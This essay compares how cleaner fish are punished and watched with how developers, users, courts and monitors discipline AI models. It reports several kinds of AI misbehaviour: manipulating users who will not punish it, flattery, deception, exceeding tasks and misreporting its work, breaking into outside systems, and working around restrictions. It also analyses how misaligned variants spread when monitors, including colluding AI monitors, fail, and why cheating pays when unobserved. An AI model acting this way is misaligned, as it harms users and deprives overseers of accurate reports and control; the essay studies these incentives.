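Bshary and Bshary's team watched 12 blennies on Egyptian patch reefs for a total of 72 hours and recorded 1,932 encounters. The other fish was aggressive in 1,200 of them. Residents were more aggressive than visitors after a bite, when a blenny crept up on them, and even when one was passing by. Visitors usually left the patch instead.

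Residents chased more than visitors did after a bite, and the difference was just as clear among species of similar length, so size doesn't explain it. A general habit of defending territory doesn't explain it either, since residents without territories also chased more than visitors. Pain is an unlikely explanation because larger residents tended to chase more than smaller ones, although the same bite should hurt a small fish more. The chase also brings no immediate relief, because a blenny almost always bites once and retreats, whatever its victim does.

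The benefit of punishing comes later. *To punish or not to punish* (2010) summarizes a second study by the same two biologists, who tested this with coloured plates. One plate withdrew whenever a blenny bit it, and another chased the blenny. People who did not know the plates' histories then offered both at once. Of 18 blennies, 17 attacked the withdrawing plate more often.

### Whom a chase protects

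Many resident fish live in shoals, where chasing a blenny also helps the chaser's neighbours. On the reef, blennies that had just been chased by a scalefin anthias, a small shoaling fish, were more likely to attack a different species next. When they did, every anthias in the shoal got a respite, including those that hadn't joined the chase. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and call those who enjoy it without contributing free riders.

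Suppose chasing the blenny takes 1 unit of effort and spares the shoal 20 units of harm. If the blenny picks its victims at random, the chaser's share of the benefit is 20/*n* in a shoal of *n* fish. That share is 2 in a shoal of ten, which is more than the effort of the chase, but only 0.2 in a shoal of 100, where a fish does better to leave the chasing to others.

The fish follow this logic only in part. Among the residents that Bshary and Bshary watched, locally more abundant species chased less, with correlations between −0.40 and −0.49 for the three kinds of aggression. But even fish in large groups chased about half the time, far more often than expected if they gained only an equal share of the benefit.

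Fish that free ride by leaving others to chase blennies may be taking a risk, because blennies may choose victims that don't chase. In another tank experiment, eight blennies met two identical-looking plates, one that always chased them after a bite and one that never did. Overall they preferred the plate that never chased, though only three clearly learned the difference within 80 presentations. Telling one anthias from a hundred others must be harder than telling two plates apart.

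For *Spatial Group Structure as Potential Mechanism to Maintain Cooperation in Fish Shoals*, Cisarovsky, Bshary and colleagues marked 21 to 28 anthias on each of five reefs and mapped where they swam. Individuals kept to different parts of the reef, and most returned to the same spot within ten seconds of an attack. The blennies stayed close to their holes. A blenny therefore deals mostly with the same few neighbours, and a fish that chases it is likely to be among its next potential victims.

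This shrinks *n* in the calculation, but it is hard to know by how much. A typical marked fish shared only about 40% of its space with other marked fish, but most of the 100 to 200 fish in each shoal were unmarked, so the real overlap was larger. Cisarovsky and colleagues also did not measure whether the fish that chased most suffered fewer bites.

The result of a chase also depends on the blenny. *Individual Differences in Foraging Strategies of Parasitic Sabre-Tooth Blennies* reports that some blennies first choose a place to hunt, while others first choose a type of victim. Chasing a blenny may be useless if it returns to its favourite spot regardless of what happened there. If a blenny avoids the chaser but keeps biting the same species, the chase doesn't protect the rest of the shoal.

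### What happens to a thumbs-down

A user who notices a bad answer can complain in the conversation, much as a client fish chases a cleaner that cheated it. The model reads the complaint before its next reply, so the rest of the conversation may improve at once. Without stored notes, the improvement ends when the conversation does. The improvement may also not be real, because a model trained on users' approval may apologise and change even a correct answer.

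A cheated user can also press the thumbs-down button, which most chat assistants offer. The developer records the click, often with the conversation. The click normally doesn't reach the model that gave the answer, and the model keeps answering this user and everyone else as before.

The developer then combines the click with clicks from millions of other people and uses them in the training and version tests described earlier. Staff may also read some of the conversations to look for faults. Any resulting change appears in a later model, which may arrive weeks or months afterwards. That model treats the people who complained no better than anyone else.

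The user is therefore in a much worse position than a fish in a shoal. The user will probably meet the assistant again, and the developer can recognise the account, but the user's share of any improvement is one part in many millions. Pressing the feedback button takes almost no effort, so annoyance may be reason enough to do it. But people who click out of annoyance are reporting that an answer displeased them, not that the assistant cheated them.

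Because of this difference, users can end up punishing honesty more often than dishonesty. As an invented example, suppose users spot and mark down 20 of every 1,000 flattering falsehoods, but also mark down 100 of every 1,000 answers that are true and unwelcome. A model trained only on those clicks would learn that an unwelcome truth is five times as likely to be marked down as a flattering falsehood. Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days for being too flattering. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

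Feedback can also teach a model whom to cheat. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded manipulative answers, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well towards the rest. Like the blennies that learned to tell the plates apart, the models mostly cheated those who did not punish them.

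A developer could make complaining worthwhile by having the assistant remember each user's complaints and adjust to them. Each user would then get most of the benefit of complaining, just as an anthias gets most of the benefit of punishing a blenny that remembers it. But users who don't complain would lose the little protection they now get from other people's feedback, and a model trained for approval could learn to be careful only with people who complain.

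### Punishment through the courts

Lawsuits make developers pay directly, and they can combine grievances too small to pursue alone. Hardly anyone would sue over a biased recommendation that cost them $20, but a state attorney general can act for every resident of the state at public expense. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) reports that American states are mostly using existing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws for this, without waiting for new AI laws.

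The largest wave of lawsuits so far came in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company on a single day, after Florida had sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Most of the harms they list are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as encouragement of suicide and dangerous medical advice, but they also list bad tax advice.

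The states also point to the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. If courts accept this, flattery could cost developers money even where nobody can trace an injury to a particular answer. But no court has yet ruled on these allegations or on those in five private suits filed that week. A developer may have replaced the model several times before a court rules.

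Completed cases of 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of what developers have actually lost:

- In February 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 because it had never tested whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer.
- In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that age verification was one of the issues.
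- Companion platforms have also settled five wrongful-death cases, according to Mills, for sums that the parties have not made public.
- In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

A fine of €5 million is about five hours' revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year, though it is a much larger burden for a small company like the one behind Replika. Anthropic's settlement came to about 30% of its annualised revenue at the time, so legal penalties can be large enough that even a leading developer must take them seriously. But that money went to authors, who could point to copies of their books as evidence. None of these four penalties was for misleading a user in an ordinary answer. That kind of harm is harder to document and usually does less damage to any one person.

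California has tried to make it worthwhile for individuals to sue. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, lets people injured by a violation claim at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for a regulator to act. However, the law mainly requires companion apps to disclose that they are AI and to have procedures for users at risk of suicide, and it doesn't require their answers to be honest.

A few cases threaten a company's survival, as a grouper threatens a cleaner's. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without safeguards from third parties. An order like that could cost far more than any fine. Unlike a cleaner, a company can read about what happened to a competitor and change its product before anyone sues it.

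The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a companion platform, may not be a clear warning of this kind. Families had sued the company, alleging that teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company filed for protection from its creditors on October 12, 2026, and blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) emphasises how fast it was losing money. Lawsuits may have hastened its end, but competitors could reasonably conclude that its main mistake was spending too much.

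The bankruptcy also put users' privacy at risk. The company planned to auction its platform on December 1, along with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). When a cleaner fish dies, its clients lose a service, but nobody else acquires what the cleaner knew about them.

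### How large a penalty has to be

Mohseni uses a simple model to show how strong sanctions must be to keep misaligned AI from spreading. An aligned variant leaves people a share *x*ₐ of the resources it handles and keeps the rest, 1 − *x*ₐ. A misaligned variant leaves them nothing, but monitors detect it with probability *q* and then take away a fraction σ of its resources, so on average it keeps 1 − σ*q*.

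The model assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population, it changes at the rate

*z*(1 − *z*)(*x*ₐ − σ*q*).

A few misaligned variants will therefore multiply and take over if the average penalty, σ*q*, is smaller than *x*ₐ, which is what a variant gains by leaving people nothing. They will die out if the average penalty is larger.

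Suppose aligned variants leave people a tenth of the resources (*x*ₐ = 0.1) and a misaligned variant loses half of what it has when detected (σ = 0.5). If monitors catch 15% of misaligned variants, the average penalty is 0.075. A misaligned variant then keeps 0.925 on average while an aligned one keeps 0.9, so misalignment spreads. If monitors catch 30%, the average penalty is 0.15, so misaligned variants keep only 0.85 on average and die out. The two types do equally well when monitors catch 20%.

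Control is more fragile if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population. Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors report nothing, so detection falls to *q*₀(1 − *z*), where *q*₀ is the rate when all monitors are aligned. Misaligned variants then take over once their share of the population passes

1 − *x*ₐ/(σ*q*₀).

With a *q*₀ of 0.3, this threshold is 1 − 0.1/0.15, or one third. When a fifth of the population is misaligned, detection is 24% and misalignment declines. When two fifths are misaligned, detection is 18% and misalignment grows, which weakens detection further. This matters because developers already use models to grade and monitor other models. Mohseni recommends taking monitors from outside the population they watch.

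For commercial assistants, the model's weakest assumption is about what makes variants spread. A developer decides which versions to copy, and an assistant that gives its users nothing would soon have no users. If good service attracts customers, part of what an aligned variant leaves to people comes back to the developer as revenue, and a smaller penalty is enough. The model fits better where users can't tell they are getting less, because then the developer keeps the gain and loses few customers.

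Under this model, fines alone may not be enough. For the most serious violations, which include some kinds of harmful manipulation, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If turnover is used as the measure of resources, σ is at most 0.07 for a large company. Even if every violation were detected, the fine would not outweigh a gain of 0.1. An order to withdraw the AI model would raise σ to 1, and a detection rate just above 10% would then be enough to outweigh the same gain.

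Subtle cheating is harder to stop. Mohseni's model compares only variants that leave people their full share with variants that leave them nothing. A variant that leaves 0.08 instead of 0.1 gains only 0.02, so with σ at 0.5 it spreads if monitors detect it less than 4% of the time. A slight bias towards a sponsor, or a little extra flattery, could easily be detected less often than that.

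## Discipline by a partner who shares the client

Adult cleaners often live in pairs, a male with the largest female of his harem, and the two often clean a large client together. If one bites, the client may leave them both. The biter gets a mouthful of mucus, while its partner loses the rest of the meal and gets nothing in return.

Sharing a client makes biting more tempting. Suppose a client still carries parasites worth 10 units of food, a bite of mucus is worth 3, and clients leave after half of all bites. A cleaner working alone gains 3 by biting but loses 5 on average, so it does better to hold back. Two cleaners would get 5 each from the parasites. The biter still gains 3 but now loses only 2.5 on average, and its partner loses the other 2.5. Holding back is also worth less, because the partner may bite a moment later and drive the client off anyway.

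### Why two cleaners might race to bite

In 2008, Bshary, Grutter and colleagues, in *Pairs of cooperating cleaner fish provide better service quality than singletons*, worked out when this temptation should ruin the service. In their model, the client has a 50% chance of leaving after each bite, so it suffers two bites per visit on average, and cleaners that bite less often keep it longer. Let *g*(*t*) be the share of a client's parasites that a lone cleaner eats in a visit of length *t*. Let *b* be the value of a bite of mucus, measured against all the parasites on a client, and *t*₀ the wait for the next client. A lone cleaner's food per unit of time is

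(*g*(*t*) + 2*b*) / (*t* + *t*₀).

If two cleaners find parasites twice as fast as one and share everything equally, each gets

(½*g*(2*t*) + *b*) / (*t* + *t*₀).

For example, suppose *g*(*t*) is 1 − e^(−*t*), *b* is 0.1 and *t*₀ is 1. A lone cleaner then does best with visits of length 0.87, in which it eats 58% of the parasites. A cooperating pair does best with visits of length 0.63 and eats 72%. The client loses two bites of mucus either way, so it does better with the pair. If both cleaners in the pair bit as often as a lone cleaner does, the client would leave after 0.44, and the cleaners would spend more of their day waiting.

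But each member of the pair can gain by biting a little more often than its partner. In this example no level of restraint is stable, and both cleaners bite as soon as the client arrives. Each then gets 0.10 units of food per unit of time instead of the 0.28 it would get if they cooperated, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When mucus is worth less, partial restraint can also be stable. With *b* at 0.05, selfish cleaners could settle on visits of 0.54, while a cooperating pair would choose 0.69.

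### Pairs serve better

Bshary and colleagues watched 12 pairs at Ras Mohammed for 400 minutes each. Clients jolted less often with a pair than they would have if the male and the female had each behaved as they did alone, so the partners were not racing to bite. Most of the improvement came from the females. The two sexes caused jolts at similar rates when working alone, but in a pair the female caused significantly fewer than the male. Observers could not tell which cleaner caused about a third of the jolts and divided these equally between the two, so the real difference may have been larger.

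In tanks, ten pairs fed from plates that disappeared as soon as either fish ate prawn. For each flake item, they ate almost half as much prawn as the same fish did alone. All ten females showed more restraint when the male was there. Males also showed more restraint, but when a pair lost its plate, the male had eaten the prawn about 70% of the time.

The field comparison has a weakness. A second cleaner is more likely to join a long visit than a short one, so the visits that one cleaner handles alone are not typical. Gingins and Bshary (2015), in *Pairs of cleaner fish prolong interaction duration with client reef fish*, dealt with this by catching one member of each of 11 pairs and keeping it in a net bag for 45 minutes while they watched the other. They compared visits in which the client had sought cleaning, no other client was waiting, and the client ended the visit. Clients jolted 9%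 less often with a pair than with a single cleaner and stayed 5% longer.

In separate observations, two cleaners together took 1.81 times as many nibbles per second as one. Combined with the jolt rates, this suggests that a client got about twice as much cleaning per jolt from a pair. The estimate is rough because the jolts and nibbles came from different fish, and the difference in jolt rates was not statistically significant. Still, if the two cleaners had raced to bite, the client would have jolted far more often.

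### The male's chase

Males chase females that cheat, which is part of the explanation. In the 2008 tank experiment, a typical male chased his partner every time she had eaten the prawn. He also chased her about half the time when he had eaten it himself, so some of the chasing was not a response to her cheating.

Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, in *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (2010), tested whether the chases change the female's behaviour. They gave eight pairs a plate, took it away when either fish ate prawn, and offered another plate a minute later. After a chase, all eight females ate more flake items per prawn item than they had from the first plate, and the males got more food. In other trials, where a partition kept the male from reaching the female, females that had cheated were just as likely to cheat again, and the males ate no more than before.

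Females did not improve behind the partition, so the change after a chase can't have been just a return to normal after an unusually greedy turn. The trials also suggest that losing the plate once was not enough to change a female's behaviour a minute later, although cleaners do learn from such losses over many trials.

Raihani and colleagues call this third-party punishment because the client, not the male, is the victim of the bite. In human experiments, bystanders often pay to punish a cheat even though they gain nothing, whereas the male cleaner does gain. Live Science's *Fish Punish Fish For Bad Manners* quotes Raihani as saying that males are "not really sticking up for the clients" and want to secure a decent meal.

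Females don't punish males, although males cheat more. In *Male Fish Punish Unruly Females* (Handwerk, 2010), Bshary compares the female's position to working with the boxer Mike Tyson, whom few people would dare to punish for cheating.

### When males chase hardest

In a 2012 study, Raihani and others varied how much food the male stood to lose, using a method described in Practical Fishkeeping's *Male Cleaners punish cheating females according to size*. Twelve pairs fed from plates that held two prawn items and either eight or four flake items, so losing the fuller plate meant losing more food. Males chased most when the female had made them lose the larger meal and was close to their own size. When the female was relatively small, the size of the lost meal made no clear difference. A further experiment paired females with males of similar or different size. Males chased females of similar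 size harder, and females that were chased harder were less likely to take prawn from the next plate.

The female's size matters because all cleaners are born female and the largest fish in a group becomes male. Grutter suggested that males may punish females partly to stop them eating so much that they grow into rivals (University of Queensland, *The cleaner fish*, 2011).

Males are also harder on strangers. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary (2012), in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males*, tested 24 females with their own partners and with unfamiliar males of the same size as those partners. The unfamiliar males were more aggressive, and the females ate more flake items per prawn item with them. The researchers excluded one pair because the female, who was only half a centimetre shorter than the unfamiliar male, dominated him immediately.

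Raihani and colleagues suggest that a male loses less when his own mate cheats than when a stranger does, because his mate may turn the extra food into eggs that he will fertilise. Alternatively, males may be establishing dominance over the stranger. The study was too short to tell which explanation is right.

Harder chases were followed by less cheating a minute later, but this result was barely statistically significant (P = 0.048), and the researchers found no effect after 30 to 60 minutes. Even a brief improvement can still make a chase worthwhile, because the pair will soon have another client.

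Females seem to respond somewhat to whether the male can see them. McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021), in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, put the male behind either a transparent or an opaque partition. The females ate an average of 4.5 flake items before taking prawn when the male was visible, and 3.6 when he was not. The difference was larger for females with more punitive partners. But the opaque partition also hid the male from the female, so she may have been responding to his absence. Once released, males that had seen nothing were as likely to punish cheating as those that had watched, perhaps because the females behaved differently after cheating.

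If the male is only protecting his meal, he should ignore a bite that doesn't make the client leave. None of these experiments tested this, because eating prawn always ended the meal. An experimenter could test it by letting the female eat prawn from a plate that stays. A male that fears a rival might still chase a large female.

### Developers correcting their own models

A developer is in a similar position to the male cleaner because it may lose a customer over its model's answer, but it has far more control. The safeguards OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra include monitoring of everything the model does, even its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it.

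On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, cited high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to describe its actions accurately.

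OpenAI gave up a launch by making this decision, which is evidence that a developer will hold back a model that behaves badly. But it doesn't show that the company would stop a profitable form of cheating. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work can ruin a customer's software, and the customer will often find out. So OpenAI had good reason to stop this behavior to protect its own sales.

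Developers have also acted after their models harmed outsiders. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks after some of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had learned of the break-in only a week after it happened. It then increased monitoring and improved the isolation of its test environments.

Anthropic took longer to discover a smaller incident. On October 9, 2026, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which says that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false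 tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A male cleaner learns that something is wrong when the client swims off, but Anthropic lost nothing when Claude sent the false tip, which may help explain why nobody noticed for so long. Both companies were looking for this kind of misbehaviour and had strong reasons to prevent it, yet they found out late. They would probably be slower to find cheating that raised revenue and drew no outside complaints.

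The male chases because he has already lost food, whereas a developer often has to decide how seriously to take a risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026, days after Anthropic said its own safeguards were good enough to continue. The two companies may have faced different risks, but each was largely assessing its own. Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to avoid both a scandal and a delay.

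### Firms that share a customer

Two cleaners that share a client are even more like two companies behind one assistant. A shop might offer its customers an assistant that runs on another company's model. If the assistant misleads customers, they may stop using the shop, while the model's developer loses only a small part of its income. The shop therefore has the stronger reason to correct the assistant.

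In April 2025, an AI support agent at Cursor, a coding tool built largely on other companies' models, invented a rule against using the program on more than one device. Some customers said they were cancelling. The company apologised and began labelling its AI support replies. It had a strong incentive to act quickly, because the false rule was publicly driving away paying customers and earned the company nothing.

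But a firm like this usually can't retrain the model it rents. It can change its instructions to the model, check answers before customers see them, or switch to another developer's model. A large buyer may be able to demand changes, but a small one is more like the female cleaner, with little power over a partner that cheats.

The firm may also be the one that cheats, for example by telling the model to recommend the firm's products whatever the customer needs. The developer can then cut off the firm's access. But the developer is paid for each of those conversations, so it has little reason to look closely unless the firm's conduct starts to damage the developer's reputation.

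Developers also use this power to protect their position. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude that it had given Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic did not want to supply a rival, and nobody had accused Windsurf of cheating its users. Similarly, a male cleaner may chase a female harder when she is big enough to replace him.

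### Faults worth fixing

A developer's incentive to fix a fault depends on how much money the fault loses and how much it brings in. Suppose a fault affects a million users, each of whom would bring in another $100, and 1% of them notice and leave. The developer loses $1 million, so a repair that costs $300,000 is worthwhile. But if the fault also brings in $2 per user from a sponsor, the developer makes more money by leaving it alone.

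Developers therefore have good reason to stop an agent from deleting files or inventing a refund policy. They have less reason to stop it from padding answers that customers pay for by length, or from flattering people in ways they enjoy. Other faults, such as small errors in a language few of the staff can read, neither earn money nor drive anyone away. These may last for years because nobody loses enough to look for them.

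The male appears to be lenient towards his own mate. If he tolerates her cheating because he shares in the benefit, we should expect a developer to be even more lenient with its AI assistant, since the developer receives the money directly.

A developer withdrawing a version that was making money and that users had not complained about would be strong evidence against this view. OpenAI's reversal of a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 doesn't count, because users had already noticed the flattery. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports a case from March 2026 that comes closer. OpenAI indefinitely halted a sexually explicit mode for ChatGPT, which could have attracted a lot of use, saying it wanted to study how intimate chats affect users. But Newser also describes the project as one of several "side quests" the company had dropped,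 so OpenAI may mainly have wanted to concentrate on other products.

### Who disciplines the developer?

The female does not discipline the male. He took the prawn more often than she did, and only the client could punish him for it. A developer that profits from cheating is in much the same position, since it can correct the model but no larger partner can correct the developer.

The developer's safety staff can object, and their tests led to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra's launch. But the company's managers can overrule them. A business customer that buys a lot could threaten to leave, although it may care more about price and performance than about how the developer treats everyone else.

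Rival developers are strong enough to do damage and know what to look for, but they don't share customers the way paired cleaners do. A male cleaner loses the client when his female partner drives it away, whereas a developer may gain a customer when a rival drives one away. Rivals are likely to want to stop each other's cheating only when a scandal would make people distrust all assistants. Otherwise they gain more by exposing it afterwards, or by copying it if it makes money and nobody notices. Outside auditors could discipline developers better, if their income doesn't depend on pleasing the developer they audit.

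Developers reply that they don't need a disciplinarian, because their business depends on trust. In January 2026, when OpenAI announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT, it promised that advertisements would not influence answers and said it put users' trust ahead of revenue. The argument is sound, because a company that hopes to serve someone for ten years has much more to lose than a cleaner whose client will be back in half an hour. Trust is also worth more as people give assistants access to their email, money and medical records, and a company caught abusing it could lose millions of customers at once.

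This argument is stronger for deliberate schemes than for cheating that nobody planned. A developer that secretly sold recommendations would be taking a serious risk even if users noticed nothing, because the contracts, engineers or sponsors involved could expose it. But if a developer releases a slightly more flattering version of its assistant because it beat the old one in a test, there is no secret deal to leak, and users may even trust the new version more.

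## Being watched by others

A client waiting its turn can see how the cleaner treats the fish ahead of it, and can keep away if that fish gets bitten. Biologists use the term image scoring for deciding whether to deal with a provider based on how it treats others. If clients do this, a cleaner that bites can lose its next client as well as its current one, so cleaners should bite less when other fish are near. A change in behaviour caused by being watched is called an audience effect.

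### What waiting clients do

In 1999, a researcher spent an hour at each of 28 cleaning stations on Egyptian reefs and noted whether arriving clients stopped and spread their fins to invite inspection before the cleaner touched them. The researcher also noted how the previous visit had ended. The ending counted as a conflict if the client jolted and then darted off or chased the cleaner, and as peaceful if the cleaner left a motionless client or the client swam slowly away.

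Clients were most likely to invite inspection if a visit had ended peacefully within the last five seconds, and least likely if one had just ended in conflict. After a longer gap, the likelihood was in between, however the previous visit had ended. Nine resident species and ten visitor species showed the same pattern.

The researcher chose the five-second limit in advance, guessing that a fish arriving within that time could have seen the previous visit. Clients that arrived later may never have seen the bite, so the data don't show that clients forget it after five seconds. A simpler possible explanation than image scoring is that a fish darting away alarms others nearby, whatever made it flee. The cleaner loses a client either way, though perhaps only briefly.

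### Two plates that leave together

*Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (Bshary and Grutter, 2006) reports two tank experiments, one on the clients and one on the cleaners. In the first, a bream sat between two one-way mirrors. Through each it could see a cleaner with a model of a client, but the cleaners couldn't see the bream. One model had mashed prawn on it, and its cleaner had learned to feed there. The other model had no food, and its cleaner mostly ignored it. In ten minutes, the feeding cleaners spent an average of 250 seconds with their models, and the others spent 20.

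Bshary and Grutter ran this test with 14 breams in each of two years. In both years, the breams spent significantly more than half their time near the feeding cleaner. The other cleaner was idle and had not cheated anyone, so this is weaker evidence than if the breams had avoided a cleaner they had seen bite.

In the second experiment, each plate held two flake items and two prawn items. All 24 cleaners had already learned that a plate disappears when they eat prawn from it, and they were now given two plates at once. For 12 of the fish, eating prawn from a plate removed only that plate. For the other 12, eating prawn from the first plate removed both, as if a watching client had seen the bite and left.

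With independent plates, a cleaner could get the most food, six items, by eating both flakes and then one prawn from each plate. With linked plates, eating prawn from the first plate meant getting nothing from the second, so the cleaner did best to eat only the two flakes from the first plate and then three items from the second, five in total.

After six practice rounds, Bshary and Grutter tested the fish in 20 more. Cleaners with linked plates ate a larger share of flakes from the first plate than the other group did, and a larger share than they themselves ate from the second plate or from a plate offered alone. The other group treated all three plates alike, so more food alone doesn't make cleaners more restrained.

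The typical cleaner with linked plates still lost the second plate in most rounds, because it ate only flakes from the first plate in just seven of the 20. The typical cleaner in the other group ate only flakes in one or two rounds.

### Live fish in place of plates

In *Adjustments of levels of cooperation in cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus*, Pinto (2015) points out that the plates may have tested only whether cleaners can solve a feeding puzzle, which other animals might solve too. Pinto and colleagues therefore repeated both halves of the work with live fish and published the results in 2011.

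They again put breams between one-way mirrors, but this time the breams watched cleaners serve live surgeonfish. Breams spent less time near cleaners that spent longer serving parasitised surgeonfish (a correlation of −0.88), the opposite of the 2006 result. Pinto attributes this to longer visits containing more jolts, and the breams also spent less time near pairs with more jolts (−0.74). The number of jolts per second made no clear difference. Only three of the 101 jolts led the surgeonfish to flee or chase the cleaner, so seeing a jolt may be enough to deter a watcher.

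The evidence for this explanation is thin, because it comes from only ten pairs of cleaners and surgeonfish. Cleaning time and the number of jolts rose together almost perfectly, and cleaning time predicted the breams' behaviour better, so they may have avoided long visits for some reason other than jolts. If they were counting jolts, their rule was crude, because it penalises a cleaner for serving a client twice as long at the same standard. But a fish that usually sees only the last moments of a visit can't work out the rate of jolts.

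The test of the cleaners is more convincing. Each cleaner served a surgeonfish for ten minutes with a bream visible in the next tank and ten minutes with the bream hidden, in an order that varied between pairs. Among 14 pairs, surgeonfish jolted less often when the bream was visible. The cleaners fed for about as long either way, but a smaller share of their mouth contacts caused jolts when the bream was visible, so they weren't just feeding less. They hadn't been trained to do this, although they may have learned it on the reef.

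Pinto then tried five more combinations of client and watcher. Across all six, clients jolted less often with an audience, but only the original pair of species showed a significant effect on its own. The largest watcher, a thicklip wrasse, had no clear effect. Pinto noticed that these wrasses kept swimming around their tank, so they may not have looked like clients waiting for service. Live clients seem to benefit from an audience, but most of the evidence comes from one surgeonfish species watched by one bream species.

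An experiment with plates showed more clearly which watchers matter. Pinto let 21 cleaners eat one item from a small plate and up to three from a large one. With practice, the cleaners ate more flakes from the small plate when this gave them access to the large one. They didn't learn to eat more flakes from the large plate when only the small one was waiting.

The reef a cleaner comes from may matter as well. According to *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, it is generally cleaners from reefs with many clients and many other cleaners that cooperate more when clients are watching. (A few cleaners do the reverse and use watchers to find victims.)

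### Cleaners that watch

Young cleaners also watch adults. In a follow-up to the experiment in which juveniles saw an adult lose its plate, 19 juveniles watched adults feed from two kinds of plate. When an adult ate prawn, experimenters left one kind in place, but pulled the other away or chased the adult with it. The juveniles later preferred the kind that had stayed in place, but showed no preference if a barrier had kept the adult from feeding. They also didn't copy an adult that favoured one colour of plate when both colours were equally rewarding, so they seem to learn from what happens to the adult rather than from its preferences.

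A reputation for chasing cheats can therefore help or hurt a client. Young cleaners that see the chase may treat the client better, or they may serve another client instead.

Cleaners may also keep track of what a particular partner can see. In the experiment described earlier, females ate prawn sooner when an opaque partition hid the male. In a second experiment, McAuliffe and colleagues let females from 11 pairs choose between a plate behind an opaque barrier and one behind a clear barrier. In the first 12 trials, females chose the hidden plate more often when the male could have seen them at the other plate, but this pattern reversed in the next 12.

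The females may have learned that hiding didn't help. Males punished them more after they had fed behind the opaque barrier, even when the males could not have seen the choice, so the females' behaviour may again have revealed what they had done. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that cleaners first became sensitive to what others can see because clients watch them, and later applied this sensitivity to their mates. This is plausible, but an effect that disappears within 24 trials is weak support for it.

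### When a watcher is worth more than a bite

Suppose that *p* is the chance that a client is watching and will react to what it sees. Let *V* be the value of that client to the cleaner, and *g* what the cleaner gains by cheating its current client. If the cleaner can't tell whether anyone is watching, it does better to cooperate when

*pV* > *g*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *g* is 1, *V* is 4 and *p* is 0.3. Then *pV* is 1.2, so the cleaner always does better by cooperating. But if it can recognise watchers, it can cooperate when one is present and cheat on the other 70% of visits. It then gains an average of 1.9 per visit, compared with 1.2 if it always cooperates and 1 if it always cheats.

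If the cleaner can always tell whether it is being watched, a larger penalty doesn't help. Even if *V* were 1,000, the cleaner could cheat safely in the 70% of visits that nobody watches. If it sometimes misses a watcher, a larger penalty can work, but it has to be much larger. When the cleaner notices half of the watchers, about 18% of the visits that seem unwatched have a watcher, and *V* must exceed 5.7 to deter cheating when the cleaner notices no watcher. If it notices nine in ten, *V* must exceed 24.

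### Users cannot see each other's conversations

A person using an assistant can't normally watch it serve the next person, because conversations are private. Users learn how it behaves with others from reviews, news reports, screenshots and public test results. These are slower than watching a fish jolt, but they can reach millions of people.

Screenshots and news reports show how many bad cases there were but not how common they are, and Pinto's breams may have had the same problem. Suppose one assistant cheats in one of every million conversations and has 100 million conversations a day, while another cheats ten times as often but has only one million. The first produces 100 cases a day and the second ten, so someone who counts news stories would avoid the first, even though it cheats less often.

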